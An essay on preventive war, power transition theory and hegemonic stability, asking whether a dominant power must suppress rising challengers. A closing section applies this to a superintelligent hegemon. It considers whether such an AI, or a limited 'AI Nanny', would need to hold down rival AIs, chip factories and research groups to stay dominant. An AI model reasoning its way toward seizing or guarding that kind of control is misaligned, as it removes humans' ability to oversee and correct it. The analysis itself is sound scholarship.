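# Must a dominant power suppress its rising challengers? Power transitions, preventive war and hegemonic order, and what they imply for a superintelligent hegemon

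## The argument that a dominant power must suppress its challengers

The Peloponnesian War, which began in 431 BC, set Athens against Sparta, long the leading military power among the Greek cities. The Athenian general Thucydides described each side's grievances in *History of the Peloponnesian War* (1914 edition), but he thought the real cause was the growth of Athenian power. In Richard Crawley's translation, that growth, and "the alarm which this inspired in Lacedaemon [Sparta], made war inevitable". Scholars of international relations have drawn a general question from that sentence: can a dominant power let another power grow up beside it, or must it hold the other down?

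The danger is popularly called the "Thucydides Trap". The novelist Herman Wouk used the image in a 1980 lecture, and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison made it famous with a 2017 book, according to CNA's *Xi’s ‘Thucydides’ Trap’ warning during summit with Trump revives debate*. On 14 May 2026 China's president, Xi Jinping, asked Donald Trump in Beijing whether their countries could "overcome the Thucydides Trap and create a new paradigm of major-country relations", according to the state newspaper Global Times' *Xi holds talks with Trump in Beijing* (2026). At the White House on 24 September, Xi said, "The Thucydides Trap can be overcome." Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) of that speech also has him asking that the competition be "a race of catching up with one another". That suits the power that is behind, but being caught is what the dominant power fears. A rising power's leader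 also has obvious reasons to tell the dominant power that it need not worry. Wang (2026), in *How US and China can nimbly escape the Thucydides Trap*, an opinion piece on the September visit, argues that much of China's rise has already happened, so the harder question is whether each government can accommodate the other's ambitions.

### Anarchy, hegemony and the choices open to a dominant power

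Scholars call the world of states anarchic because no authority stands above states. This kind of anarchy need not be chaotic, and most borders are quiet most of the time. But nobody can reliably enforce a promise between two governments or rescue one whose neighbour invades, so each state has to protect itself.

The dominant power, or hegemon, is the actor with the most power in a system and the most influence over its rules. A challenger is an actor that could grow to match the dominant power. Many studies define parity, or rough equality of power, as the challenger having at least 80 per cent of the dominant power's capabilities. A power transition is the period in which the challenger catches up with and overtakes the dominant power. A dissatisfied or revisionist power is a state that wants to change the rules or the distribution of benefits under them. A challenger is not necessarily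 hostile or dissatisfied.

The most violent way a dominant power can respond to a rising challenger is preventive war, which it starts now to avoid facing a stronger opponent later. *Preventive War*, by the political scientist Jack Levy, gives Germany in 1914 as an example. Following the historian Fritz Fischer, Levy writes that German leaders wanted war to block Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilize first. Historians still argue over how much that motive mattered. A government can also use force on a smaller scale, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981.

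Containment means limiting a challenger's influence or growth through alliances, deterrence and economic denial, without war. The United States used it against the Soviet Union after 1947, with NATO, a nuclear arsenal and restrictions on the export of strategic goods. Accommodation means granting the challenger status, territory, influence or a share in making the rules. In 1901 Britain gave up its treaty right to prevent the United States from controlling a Central American canal alone, one of several concessions to a country that was overtaking it. A dominant power can also strengthen itself without acting against the challenger directly, by arming, finding allies or reviving its own economy.

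Suppression is any deliberate effort to stop or reverse a challenger's growth in power, by force or by other means. An embargo on machine tools counts if it is meant to slow the challenger's industry, but an alliance that only deters the challenger from invading a neighbour does not. The claim that a dominant power must suppress its challengers is therefore weaker than the claim that it must fight them, and evidence against preventive war is not necessarily evidence against embargoes.

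Preventive war also differs from pre-emptive war, though politicians often blur the two. A government pre-empts when it believes an attack is imminent and wants to strike first, and it fights preventively when no attack is in sight but the balance of power is moving against it. According to Levy, pre-emptors do not want war but feel they have no choice, whereas preventers want war in the short term because they expect worse conditions later. Israel's wars with Egypt include an example of each. Israel attacked in 1956 partly because Egypt's purchase of Czech arms the year before threatened to tip the balance. In June 1967, with Egyptian troops massed in Sinai, Israel struck first against an attack that its leaders described as imminent.

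### The four premises

The case for suppression, in its strictest form, runs as follows.

1. The challenger's growth will lower the dominant power's odds in a future conflict.
2. The challenger would use its new power against the dominant one and cannot now bind itself not to.
3. Suppression now costs less than the expected loss later.
4. No cheaper measure protects as well.

Therefore the dominant power must suppress.

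A little arithmetic shows how the parts depend on each other. Let L be the loss to the dominant power if a full-grown challenger turns on it, and q the chance of that if nobody interferes. Suppression costs C and does not remove the danger entirely; it brings the chance down from q to r. Premise 3 then amounts to

$$C + rL < qL$$

Suppose, for illustration, that L is 100 and q is 30 per cent, so doing nothing has an expected loss of 30. If suppression itself involves a loss of 15 and cuts the chance to 10 per cent, its total expected loss is 25, and premise 3 is true. Suppose an alliance would involve a loss of 5 and cut the chance to 15 per cent. It protects less well than suppression, so premise 4 is true as worded, but its total is 20, and a sensible government would choose it. For the argument to work, premise 4 has to make the stronger claim that no other measure leaves the dominant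 power better off than suppression does, once the loss from the measure and the remaining danger are added together.

The same numbers also show why the argument appeals most to people who expect a catastrophe. If L rises above 200 and nothing else changes, suppression becomes a better choice than the alliance, because five percentage points of risk are then worth more than the money saved. If L is the loss of everything, almost any reduction in risk will seem to justify suppression. But C seldom stays the same. Against an opponent with nuclear weapons, C may be as large as the loss that suppression is meant to avert.

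Levy's work gives the premises some empirical content. He notes that the literature consists mostly of separate hypotheses about when governments choose preventive war, with few integrated theories. Many of those hypotheses fall under one of the premises. In an earlier article, *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, Levy argued that the strength of the motive depends on how fast a state expects to decline, how far behind it expects to end up, how likely it thinks a future war is, and its chances of victory.

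A dominant power can face worse odds in a future conflict even if the challenger never catches up. Levy points out that even a limited shift erodes the stronger side's bargaining leverage, so its position may worsen without a war. Governments react most sharply when a challenger is about to cross a threshold, and acquiring a nuclear weapon is the clearest example. The danger can also come from several states together. German generals in 1914 were confident that Germany could win a one-on-one war with Russia for years to come, but they feared a war on two fronts against Russia and France by 1917. The argument for suppression depends on a forecast that the shift will last. In the mid-1930s British leaders expected Germany's gains to be temporary, which Levy considers the critical factor in their choice of appeasement.

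Premise 2 combines a guess about the challenger's intentions with the claim that its promises cannot be enforced. The guess is easier to make where there is an old rivalry or a disputed territory. Israeli leaders in 1955 believed that a "second round" with Egypt was bound to come, so the Czech arms looked to them like preparation for it. The claim about promises is more fundamental, because it holds even if the challenger is not hostile today. A friendly government can sincerely offer to respect the existing order, but its successors, with twice the army, may no longer want to, and under anarchy nobody can hold them to the offer. Scholars call this a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides would prefer to war fails because one side will later have reason to break it. Still, the lack of an enforcer shows only that a challenger could turn on the dominant power, not how likely it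 is to do so. An advocate of suppression who ignores this distinction has in effect set q at 100 per cent.

Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, thought preventive war foolish because of the harm it does to the attacker compared with the harm it averts. He called it "like suicide for fear of death". The comparison depends heavily on the odds of winning now and on how third states will behave. In a system with several great powers, a state that exhausts itself against one rival is vulnerable to the others. The value of a limited strike also depends on how quickly the target can rebuild. If the target needs only a few years, the strike has achieved little because, in the terms used above, r gradually returns towards q after the attacker has already incurred C.

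Preventive war can also do political damage, even when it succeeds. In 1936 German troops marched into the Rhineland, which the peace treaties had demilitarized, and Britain and France did not fight. Levy cites Scott Silverstone, who argues that one important reason was fear that even a successful war would weaken support at home and the legitimacy of the postwar order. Levy calls this an important line of argument that still needs testing. It is especially relevant to a hegemon, whose dominance depends partly on its influence over the rules, because others may stop accepting those rules if it attacks states for growing.

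Premise 4 may be the hardest to establish, because it requires ruling out every alternative. Levy lists covert action, armaments, allies, other forms of containment and economic revitalization, and he expects the incentive for preventive war to fall when such options are available. Covert action counts as suppression, however, if it aims to slow the challenger's growth. Israeli leaders in 1955 had sought arms from France and the United States without success, which strengthened the case for war. A rapid shift in power leaves little time to build a fleet or negotiate an alliance, so premise 4 is more plausible against a challenger that leaps ahead than against one that gains a percentage point a year.

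### Temptation, habit and necessity

People who say a dominant power "must" suppress its challengers may be making any of three claims, and the evidence for each is different.

The easiest part of the argument to support is its claim about motive, that a dominant power is tempted to suppress its challengers. In Smith's translation of *History of the Peloponnesian War* (1919), Thucydides writes that the Spartans voted for war less because of their allies' speeches than because they feared the Athenians. However, a motive can be stronger or weaker than the facts warrant. Levy reports psychological research in which people take larger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, which would push leaders of declining states towards war. But politicians also have an incentive to wait, because a leader who starts a war faces the consequences while in office, whereas one who waits can leave the problem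 to a successor.

Allison found that twelve of sixteen rivalries between a rising and a ruling power ended in war. Readers often take this as proof that dominant powers usually suppress their challengers, but a war between the two is not necessarily an attack by the ruling power to stop the other's growth. Testing the claim requires examining who attacked in each case and why. Allison told CNA that it would be wrong to call war inevitable, though not wrong to call it likely.

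The four premises are meant to show that a dominant power must suppress its challengers, in the sense that no other course is prudent. Whether suppression would be morally right is a separate question. The claim looks false as a rule for every challenger. Levy notes that Britain did not fight the United States as it rose, and that the United States did not attack to stop the Soviet Union or China from acquiring nuclear weapons. A defender of the rule could reply that restraint in those cases was a gamble that happened to succeed. This reply has some merit, since a good outcome does not prove a good decision, but it also makes the rule very hard to test against history. It is more defensible to claim that suppression is prudent when all four premises are true. How often they are all true at once is still an open question.

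Thucydides' sentence has the same ambiguity. The wording "made war inevitable" is Crawley's, and *The Thucydides Trap … or a trap for young players*, a comparison of translations in The Strategist, calls it readable but not accurate. In Benjamin Jowett's version, Athenian growth terrified the Spartans and "forced them into war". That can be read as a report of how the choice felt to the Spartans, who might have had an alternative even if they felt they had none.

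### A superintelligent hegemon

In his September speech Xi also said that China and the United States are leading nations in artificial intelligence and have a responsibility to keep it under human control. AI could change the question of whether a dominant power must suppress its challengers, either because a state's AI systems give it a decisive lead over others or because an AI system itself becomes the dominant actor. A superintelligent hegemon is a dominant actor that is, or fully relies on, an AI far more capable than humans.

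The philosopher Nick Bostrom has two terms for how far such dominance could go. A decisive strategic advantage, a central idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all others and keep that position. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which could be a machine, a tyrant or a democratic world government. An actor with a decisive strategic advantage could use it to set up a singleton, but might decline to. Bostrom's definition of a singleton includes the ability to prevent threats to its own supremacy, but having that ability does not settle whether it needs to suppress every actor whose power grows.

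A singleton would also end anarchy, at least for everyone below it. It might be able to enforce a rising challenger's promise to behave, which ordinary hegemons cannot count on doing, and that would weaken premise 2. But if a rival superintelligence could overthrow it for good, the loss L would be close to total, and the arithmetic above would favour suppression even if the overthrow were unlikely.

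This matters most for people who want a powerful AI to have a limited role. In 2012 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", a system somewhat more intelligent than humans and equipped with worldwide surveillance, that would hold back dangerous technologies until humanity understood them better. A limited guardian is attractive because it would prevent disasters and otherwise leave people to run their own affairs. But people might choose to build a second AI as capable as the guardian. If the guardian allowed this, the new AI might be able to disable it and end the protection. If it forbade this, the ban would have to cover whatever could produce a rival, including chip factories, research groups and perhaps the ambitions of whole states, so its role would no longer be limited. Goertzel's design required the guardian to cede control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years,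 but that leaves open how much growth in potential rivals it could safely tolerate before then.

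## Power transition theory: when a rising challenger makes war likely

How much growth a dominant power can tolerate depends on when a rival's growth leads to war. In his 1958 textbook *World Politics*, the American political scientist A.F.K. Organski argued that while one state is clearly ahead, no other state expects to beat it, and that war becomes likely when a dissatisfied state catches up. This was nearly the reverse of the balance-of-power view, which held that peace is safest when no state is much stronger than its rivals. Researchers have been testing and revising Organski's idea ever since, under the name of power transition theory.

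### From hierarchy to war

Organski's theory of international politics starts from a hierarchy of states, whereas most theories start from anarchy. He pictured the world as a pyramid, with the dominant power at the top, a few great powers beneath it, and the middle and small powers below them. The dominant power uses its position to set rules that suit it, and the states that benefit from those rules support them. Organski assumed that the dominant power would be satisfied with the order it had built.

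The ranking changes because countries grow at different rates, which Organski thought was mostly for internal reasons. A country's power depends on its population, how productive its people are, and how much of their output the government can collect and direct. Industrialization takes decades, so large shifts in power are slow and to some extent foreseeable. A populous country that has yet to industrialize has the most room to rise. Organski forecast the rise of China on these grounds in 1958, when it was still very poor, but he did not forecast a war. Kim and Gates (2015), in *Power Transition Theory and the Rise of China*, contrast his caution with the comparisons that people now routinely draw between China and the Germany of a century ago.

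Parity makes a war winnable for the challenger, but the challenger also needs a reason to fight. Organski argued that the reason is dissatisfaction with an order that other states set up before the challenger was strong, and that gives it less than it thinks its power deserves. He and his student Jacek Kugler wrote that "satisfied powers do not fight". A challenger that likes the existing rules can overtake the leader and keep those rules in place.

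The theory therefore depends on a combination of conditions. Fogg (2009), in *Generalizing Power Transitions as a Cause of War*, a master's thesis at MIT, describes an interaction in which a power transition raises the chance of war when the two states matter to each other and at least one of them is dissatisfied. Nicaragua overtaking Madagascar, for example, would probably not raise the chance of war, because the two states matter little to each other. Tammen, Kugler and Lemke, in *Power Transition Theory*, a summary by three of its leading researchers, call the theory a probabilistic tool, a much more modest claim than the "inevitable" in Crawley's translation of Thucydides.

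### Who attacks, and when

Organski expected the challenger to start the war before it had caught up, reasoning that it would want to speed up the transition and then rearrange the order to its own advantage. But he had only a handful of cases from the 1930s. When he and Kugler examined a longer record, they concluded that challengers attacked after overtaking the dominant power. *Power Transitions* (2000), by Ronald Tammen and several co-authors, then reported newer research in which the probability of war rises before the overtaking and falls after it. Levy traces these reversals in *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020), a set of reviews of Steve Chan's book *Thucydides's Trap?*, and concludes that the question of timing is still unresolved.

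The timing of a challenger's attack affects how much the dominant power could lose. If the challenger attacks early, while it is still weaker, the dominant power faces a destructive war but will probably win and keep its position. A challenger that waits until it is ahead is much more dangerous, though the delay also gives the dominant power more years to negotiate a deal.

Levy's main objection is to the theory's logic. A rising state has strong reason to wait, or as the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping put it, to "bide its time and hide its brilliance". The dominant power can foresee this, so it has a motive to strike first, while it still can. Organski mentioned this possibility in 1958 and remarked that a challenger would be "foolish" to attack while it was weaker, but neither he nor his followers examined the problem in much depth.

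Tammen and his co-authors offered a reason why dominant powers hold back. A preventive war would break the dominant power's own rules and unsettle the allies who rely on them, perhaps enough to split the alliance. Levy reasonably objects that allies who are content with the existing order presumably have more to fear from a new dominant power with new rules than from one broken norm. He suspects that other considerations matter more, and that in an attack on an established nuclear power, the diplomatic harm to the attacker would be trivial beside the material harm. He prefers to treat an attack by the rising power and a preventive attack by the declining power as two separate routes to war during a transition.

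Organski's version of the theory therefore does not support the claim that hegemons habitually suppress their challengers. In his account, the dominant power is satisfied and is not trying to hold anyone down, and the trouble comes from the states below it.

An advocate of suppression could still argue from the theory that, if dissatisfied challengers attack once they reach parity, the dominant power should prevent them from reaching it. That conclusion would follow if it were also true that the challenger will stay dissatisfied whatever the dominant power does, and that outsiders can stop its growth. Organski's theory includes neither assumption, and his belief that growth comes from within a country counts against the second.

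### The statistical tests

Organski and Kugler published the first systematic test in *The War Ledger* (1980). They paired the strongest states from the later nineteenth century to the 1970s and examined each pair over periods of about twenty years. They measured power by gross national product and treated two states as equal if the weaker had at least 80 per cent of the stronger's, the usual threshold. They counted only the very largest wars, of which there were four: the Franco-Prussian War, the Russo-Japanese War and the two world wars. Their results for the "contenders", the states strong enough to compete for first place, were as follows.

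| Relation between the two contenders | Cases without a major war | Cases with a major war |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 4 | 0 |
| Equal, neither overtaking the other | 6 | 0 |
| Equal, one overtaking the other | 5 | 5 |

Every war falls in the bottom row, which is what Organski would have hoped for and what a believer in the balance of power would not. If the twenty cases were independent of each other, the chance of all five wars landing among the ten overtakings by luck would be

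$$\binom{10}{5} \Big/ \binom{20}{5} = \frac{252}{15{,}504} \approx 1.6\%$$

The table counts five outbreaks from only four wars, so at least one war appears more than once. The cases are therefore not independent, and the evidence is weaker than the calculation suggests.

Half of the overtakings passed without a major war. Perhaps those challengers were satisfied, as the theory predicts, but Organski and Kugler did not measure satisfaction in this test, so the table cannot show whether they were. The 50 per cent rate of war in the bottom row is a poor estimate of q in the case for suppression, because it averages the outcomes of a few European and world crises involving challengers who wanted quite different things.

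Henk Houweling and Jan Siccama reran the test in 1988. They included all the great powers instead of only the contenders, a choice Fogg explains by the influence that every great power has on the international order. They also replaced national product with a composite index of industrial, demographic and military strength. They too found that overtaking predicted war, but like the earlier study, theirs did not measure dissatisfaction. Their result means that some of the dangerous overtakings happen between two other states, and a hegemon would not prevent those by holding down its own nearest rival.

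Later researchers tried to measure dissatisfaction, with mixed success. Woosang Kim, who extended the record back to the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, treated a state as more satisfied the more its allies resembled those of the dominant power. He also allowed for the help each side could expect from its allies. According to Fogg, Kim measured power by gross national product, which has to be reconstructed for the seventeenth century, and found that transitions led to great-power wars even then. The alliance measure is unreliable because states choose allies for many reasons, including geography, and some choose none. The United States had no alliances for most of the nineteenth century, so the measure is close to useless for the most important peaceful transition on record.

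In 1996, Douglas Lemke and Suzanne Werner instead judged a challenger committed to changing the status quo if its military spending was growing unusually fast compared with the dominant state's. They found war more likely when such a build-up coincided with parity. The measure is useful because it tracks something governments do. But a government also arms because it is afraid, or because it has already decided to fight, in which case the build-up is an early stage of the war it is meant to explain.

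Lemke and Werner's more lasting contribution was to look for power transitions among states other than the great powers. Lemke had estimated how far each state could project force, assuming that its power declines with distance, and adjusted for how many miles a day an army could cover over the terrain. For some regions, he took travel speeds from missionaries' records. Where the ranges of several states overlapped, he and Werner treated them as a small hierarchy with its own dominant power, beginning with South America. Lemke later extended the method to most of the world outside Europe and North America. The method draws sharp boundaries between hierarchies, and the Himalayas put China and India in separate ones, although the two fought a war in 1962, when they were close to parity.

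Fogg responded to that problem by dropping regions. He built a dataset of more than 571,000 observations covering nearly all pairs of states between 1821 and 2001, with a sliding scale for how much the two states mattered to each other, based on their power and the distance between them. He measured power with the Composite Index of National Capabilities, a standard measure from the Correlates of War project. He found that parity still mattered, but that the dissatisfied state "does not always or even usually provoke" the war, and that the risk was higher when relative power was changing quickly.

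If that is right, Organski was wrong about who attacks, and the declining side's fear deserves more attention than his followers have given it. But this is a student thesis, and very few of its pairs include a dominant power. It treats Iraq and Iran the same way as Britain and Germany. A hegemon may not behave like a state that is slightly stronger than its neighbor, because a hegemon has an order to protect and allies watching.

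Researchers still have no agreed way to measure dissatisfaction. Levy writes that every proposed indicator, including the interest rate at which a state can borrow, has met substantial objections, and that most tests of the theory leave the variable out. He thinks a 2018 attempt by Susan Sample is more promising. Patrick Rhamey, who defends the theory in the same roundtable, concedes that its researchers have not fully solved the problem. Without a measure of dissatisfaction, researchers can always attribute a peaceful overtaking to a satisfied challenger and a violent one to a dissatisfied challenger, so no outcome could count against the theory.

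### Allison's sixteen cases

The *Thucydides's Trap Case File* (2015), from Harvard's Belfer Center, lists sixteen cases from the past five hundred years in which a major rising power "threatened to displace" a major ruling one. Twelve ended in war, a rate of 75 per cent, compared with Organski and Kugler's 50. The criterion favours cases that ended in war, because historians are more likely to remember a rise as a threat if a war followed. A country that grew without alarming anyone is unlikely to be on the list.

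The list has also changed. Portugal and Spain in the late fifteenth century replaced the Soviet Union and Japan in the 1970s and 1980s. Both cases were peaceful, so the total is still twelve wars in sixteen cases. The swap is minor, but it shows how much discretion the compilers had. With so few cases, recoding two of the wars as peaceful would lower the rate of war to about 63 per cent.

The early entries raise more difficulties. The Habsburgs appear as the rising power against France in the first half of the sixteenth century and as the ruling power against the Ottomans from 1526, so for some decades they are both. Their wars with the Ottomans, fought on and off until 1699, count as a single case. The rivalries range from contests over land power in one part of Europe to contests over trade and empire across the globe. A war counts even if the challenger did not displace the ruling power,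 as when the Dutch Republic stayed dominant throughout its wars with England.

The word "war" also covers quite different events. Francis I of France feared encirclement after Charles of Spain was elected Holy Roman emperor in 1519, and pushed his allies to invade Habsburg lands to reverse Charles's rise. This attempt at suppression failed. Charles's forces captured Francis at Pavia in 1525, and the conflict ended in a century of Habsburg supremacy. In 1526, by contrast, the rising Ottomans attacked in Hungary. Sweden, also rising, invaded Germany in 1630, but only after the Habsburg general Albrecht von Wallenstein had planned a fleet in the Baltic. Wallenstein considered the fleet defensive, but the Swedish king, Gustavus Adolphus, saw it as part of an effort to hem Sweden in and used it to argue for war.

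The Hungarian case gives some support to the argument for suppression, because the challenger did turn its new power on the old leader. The Swedish case supports it less, because a measure meant to hold the challenger back helped to bring on the attack. The Belfer Center attributes the peace between Portugal and Spain to exhaustion, the memory of a fruitless earlier war and, above all, the pope, who drew a line between their claims and backed it with the threat of excommunication. The two crowns then moved the line by treaty in 1494. Few later rivals have had an arbiter with that kind of power over both of them.

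Chan, whose book the roundtable reviews, thinks history contains only one clear power transition, when the United States overtook Britain. Levy counts at least two more, Britain's displacement of the Netherlands in the seventeenth century and the shift from Spanish to French dominance in Europe. Scholars have therefore counted one, at least three, and sixteen transitions in the same five centuries, so any rate of war depends mainly on which list one uses.

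Tadeusz Kugler, a power transition theorist, thinks Allison's book reads like a popular rewriting of *The War Ledger*, with nearly the same countries but without the careful definitions and measurements. Allison mostly asks whether a rising power alarmed a ruling one. Organski also asked whether the rising power wanted to change the rules, which is to the theory's credit. The United States overtook Britain peacefully, which counts against a general Thucydides Trap, as Levy notes. It doesn't count against power transition theory, provided the United States really was satisfied with the existing rules.

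### Whether transitions cause wars

Lebow and Valentino (2009), in *Lost in transition*, dispute a basic premise of the theory. They argue that Europe and the wider world have almost never had a hegemon in the sense the theory requires, a state able for any extended period to order the system in its own interest and at the other great powers' expense. If so, there was usually no hegemonic position to fight over. Lebow and Valentino also find that power transitions are remarkably rare and that most have been peaceful. They argue that the wars between rising and dominant powers were not fought mainly to defend or revise the international order.

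Lebow and Valentino's most interesting claim is that power transitions are more often the result of wars than the cause. A great power can lose its rank through defeat, or ruin itself in winning, while a country that stayed out of the war moves up. Organski thought that uneven economic growth led to transitions and transitions led to wars, but Lebow and Valentino find that uneven growth has seldom produced a transition.

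If wars can change the ranking of powers, then a dominant power can in principle use force to keep a challenger down. But the dominant power may be the one that falls, possibly behind a state it was not fighting. Lebow and Valentino also find that war rarely resolves the conflicts of interest that a transition creates, so a hegemon that wins may face the same dispute again later.

Kugler's replies to Chan's similar criticisms partly answer these critics too. He says early power transition theorists never claimed that transitions cause wars, only that war is most likely during a transition. On that reading, peaceful transitions count much less against the theory. He adds that critics keep attacking the theory's early measurements, although later researchers have brought in domestic politics, status, regions, alliances and the capacity of governments. Lemke's regional hierarchies also help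 answer the complaint that transitions are rare, since they supply many more to study.

Levy points out that Organski and Kugler, along with many later theorists, called a power transition a necessary condition for great-power war, at least among the contenders. Chan lists many great-power wars that began without one. Two from 1941 are especially hard to reconcile with the claim, because Germany invaded the Soviet Union, which Chan reckons was the weaker of the two, and Japan attacked a far stronger United States. Levy accepts that transitions are neither necessary nor sufficient for war, but adds that they may still make it much more likely. Smoking, similarly, is neither necessary nor sufficient for lung cancer but greatly raises the risk. The probabilistic version of the theory survives these criticisms, but it gives a worried hegemon much less certainty than the original did.

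DiCicco and Levy (1999), in *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts*, assessed power transition theory by the standards of the philosopher Imre Lakatos. He considered a research programme progressive when its revisions led to new, testable predictions, and degenerating when they only protected its core from contrary evidence. DiCicco and Levy count Lemke's idea of multiple hierarchies as progress because it led researchers to look for transition wars in places nobody had examined. They see signs of degeneration in how the theory deals with the timing of wars, who starts them, and how power shifts lead to them. They rate the programme generally progressive, but think its future depends on fixing these anomalies.

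The weaknesses they identified are the ones that matter most for suppression, because someone deciding whether to hold a challenger down needs to know who will attack, when, and why the two sides could not make a deal. Twenty-one years later, Levy was still making the same criticisms, including that the theory lacked an account of bargaining.

### Changing a challenger's aims, or its growth

Premise 2 of the case for suppression is that the challenger would use its new strength against the dominant power. Organski's theory makes this conditional on the challenger being dissatisfied. Even this somewhat overstates the danger, since not all dissatisfied states act on their dissatisfaction. Levy distinguishes dissatisfaction from revisionism, and notes that a great power with grievances may pursue them in ways that carry less risk of war. DiCicco asks how much dissatisfaction it takes to make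 a state try to change the order, and nobody has a good answer yet.

A dominant power can reduce a challenger's dissatisfaction. Tammen and his co-authors attribute America's acceptance of the British order to British leadership, a common institutional heritage, American distance from European affairs and the profits that British capital made in the United States. A government can't create a common heritage, but it can open its markets or give a newcomer a say. Chan would add recognition of status, which some rising states want for its own sake and which a dominant power can offer without giving up much.

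It is hard to tell whether a rising power is satisfied with the existing order. Chan and Kugler, both writing in 2020, disagreed about China. Chan judged it mostly non-revisionist and thought the United States had itself been revising the order it was supposed to defend. Kugler pointed to the fights on the Indian border, the world's second-largest navy, land and sea grabs in the South China Sea and an expanding nuclear arsenal, and asked what evidence suggested that China was peaceful or would remain so. Organski had defined the dominant power as satisfied. If Chan is right to treat that as an open question, the dominant power may also be causing some of the discontent it fears.

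A challenger may also pretend to be satisfied. Duan argues in *Power transition in process* that dominant powers often fail to identify a future challenger, partly because the rising state accommodates them early on to avoid their hostility, so a contented ally and a patient rival can look the same for twenty years. Organski also did not explain how even a satisfied state could bind its successors, so the commitment problem remains.

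Suppression may then make war more likely by creating the dissatisfaction it was meant to guard against. In Organski's scheme, the chance of war is roughly the chance that the challenger reaches parity, times the chance that it is then dissatisfied, times the chance that it fights if both are true. Suppose these are 80, 40 and 50 per cent, which makes the risk 16 per cent. If an embargo cuts the chance of parity to 60 per cent but embitters the challenger, raising the chance of dissatisfaction to 70 per cent, the risk rises to 21 per cent, and the dominant power has also paid for the embargo. These numbers are invented, and a more effective embargo would give a better result. But premise 3 assumes that suppression lowers the risk, and Organski's theory gives a specific reason why it might not.

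Outsiders may also have little power to stop a large country from growing. In *The War Ledger*, Organski and Kugler projected the pre-war growth of the countries that fought in the two world wars and compared it with what happened afterwards. The losers fell furthest, but within about fifteen to twenty years they had returned to roughly their old growth path, a recovery that Organski and Kugler called the phoenix factor. Trade restrictions are therefore unlikely to hold a challenger back for a century, since even total defeat did so for only about two decades.

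Germany and Japan after 1945 are complicated examples, because the victors divided Germany, occupied both countries and then wanted the parts they controlled to recover. West Germany and Japan grew rich again as members of the American order. The United States had changed what they wanted and let their economies grow, which is roughly the opposite of suppression, though this first required their unconditional surrender.

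China's history also suggests that the strongest constraints on a country's rise are domestic. Kugler argues that China already had the population and territory of a great power, but its own government's economic policies held it back until the reforms of the late 1970s. He thinks it could have become a major global power decades earlier if the reforms had come in 1950. Duan gives two further reasons why dominant powers fail to prevent a rise. They take their dominance for granted, so they fail to offer secondary states enough incentives or to keep their leadership acceptable to those states. Sometimes a third country also becomes the target of hostility that the rising power would otherwise have attracted.

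Slowing a challenger down is easier than stopping it, but the arithmetic of growth has a catch. Suppose the challenger has a fraction s of the dominant power's output and grows faster by g a year. If parity begins at 80 per cent and ends when the challenger is 20 per cent ahead, the years until parity and the years spent in it are about

$$T_{\text{until}} = \frac{\ln(0.8/s)}{g}, \qquad T_{\text{in}} = \frac{\ln(1.2/0.8)}{g}$$

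A challenger that starts at 40 per cent of the dominant power's size and grows four percentage points a year faster reaches parity in about 17 years and stays there for 10. If the dominant power halves the gap in growth rates, this dangerous period begins after 35 years but lasts for 20. Fogg found that faster shifts carry a higher risk of war, so each of those 20 years might be safer than each of the 10 would have been, but nobody has measured whether the yearly risk would halve.

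## Hegemonic stability theory: what a dominant power gains when others grow

The arithmetic of suppression changes if the dominant power also profits from the challenger's growth. A richer neighbour buys more exports, invents more things worth copying and can pay more towards a common defence. If B is the value of those benefits, and suppression would forfeit them, premise 3 becomes

$$C + B + rL < qL$$

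In the earlier example, suppression had an expected loss of 25, against 30 for doing nothing. If B were only 6, doing nothing would be better.

Hegemonic stability theory, which the American political scientist Robert Keohane named in 1980, is largely about where such benefits come from. Its central claim is that the world economy is most likely to be open and stable when one state is much stronger than the rest. Its founders were thinking of Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States after 1945.

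### Two reasons to keep order

The economist Charles Kindleberger argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the slump of 1929 went so deep and lasted so long because Britain could no longer stabilize the world economy and the United States was not yet willing to. He wrote that "there has to be a stabilizer, one stabilizer", to buy other countries' goods in a recession, lend in a panic and keep exchange rates in some kind of order. Economists call the resulting stability a public good, because every country benefits whether or not it helped provide it. Small countries are tempted to leave the job to others because their contributions make little difference, and if all countries are small, nobody does it. A very large country gains enough from stability to provide it alone.

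The political scientists Robert Gilpin and Stephen Krasner accepted this argument but put more weight on power. *Hegemonic stability theory* (Webb and Krasner 1989) calls their view the security version. In this version, the hegemon promotes open trade because openness makes it richer and stronger without endangering it, and it uses its market, money and sometimes its army to bring other states in. Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) describes an order that the strongest state enforces mainly for its own benefit, though other states also gain some security and prosperity.

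Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, separates the "benevolent" strand of the theory from the "coercive" one. A benevolent hegemon has little to fear from a growing country, which may eventually help pay for the public good the hegemon provides. A coercive hegemon welcomes growth only while the country remains weak or friendly. According to Webb and Krasner, most later scholars adopted the public-goods version and so assumed that states care only about their own absolute gains. That assumption removes the problem of rising challengers from the theory.

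### The hegemon's dilemma

Krasner (1976), in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*, explained why a hegemon prefers open markets in terms of four things governments want: income, growth, political power and social stability. Trade raises the hegemon's income, and also raises its growth while its technological lead is widening. The hegemon gains political power because its large, advanced economy would suffer less than its partners' economies if trade stopped, which makes its threats to stop trading credible. Trade also disrupts its society less than theirs, because only a small part of its economy depends on foreign markets and its skilled workers can change jobs fairly easily.

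Krasner argued that, in the long run, openness to capital and technology can draw investment away from home and give potential competitors the knowledge to develop their own industries. A very large state can escape this only by continually inventing new industries.

The political scientist Arthur Stein described the "hegemon's dilemma". If a hegemon chooses the policies that make it richest, other countries grow even faster and its rank declines. It can protect its rank by keeping them poor, but then it will be poorer too.

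Suppose a challenger's economy starts at 40 per cent of the dominant power's. With open trade, the dominant power grows by 3 per cent a year and the challenger by 6. With closed borders, they grow by 2 and 4 per cent. By the earlier formula for time until parity, the challenger reaches 80 per cent of the dominant power's size after about 23 years with open trade and about 35 with closed borders. Closing the borders gains the dominant power about 12 years, but by year 23 its economy is about a fifth smaller than it would have been with open trade. The challenger's economy shrinks by more relative to the open-trade case, as intended, but every other state that kept trading has gained on them both.

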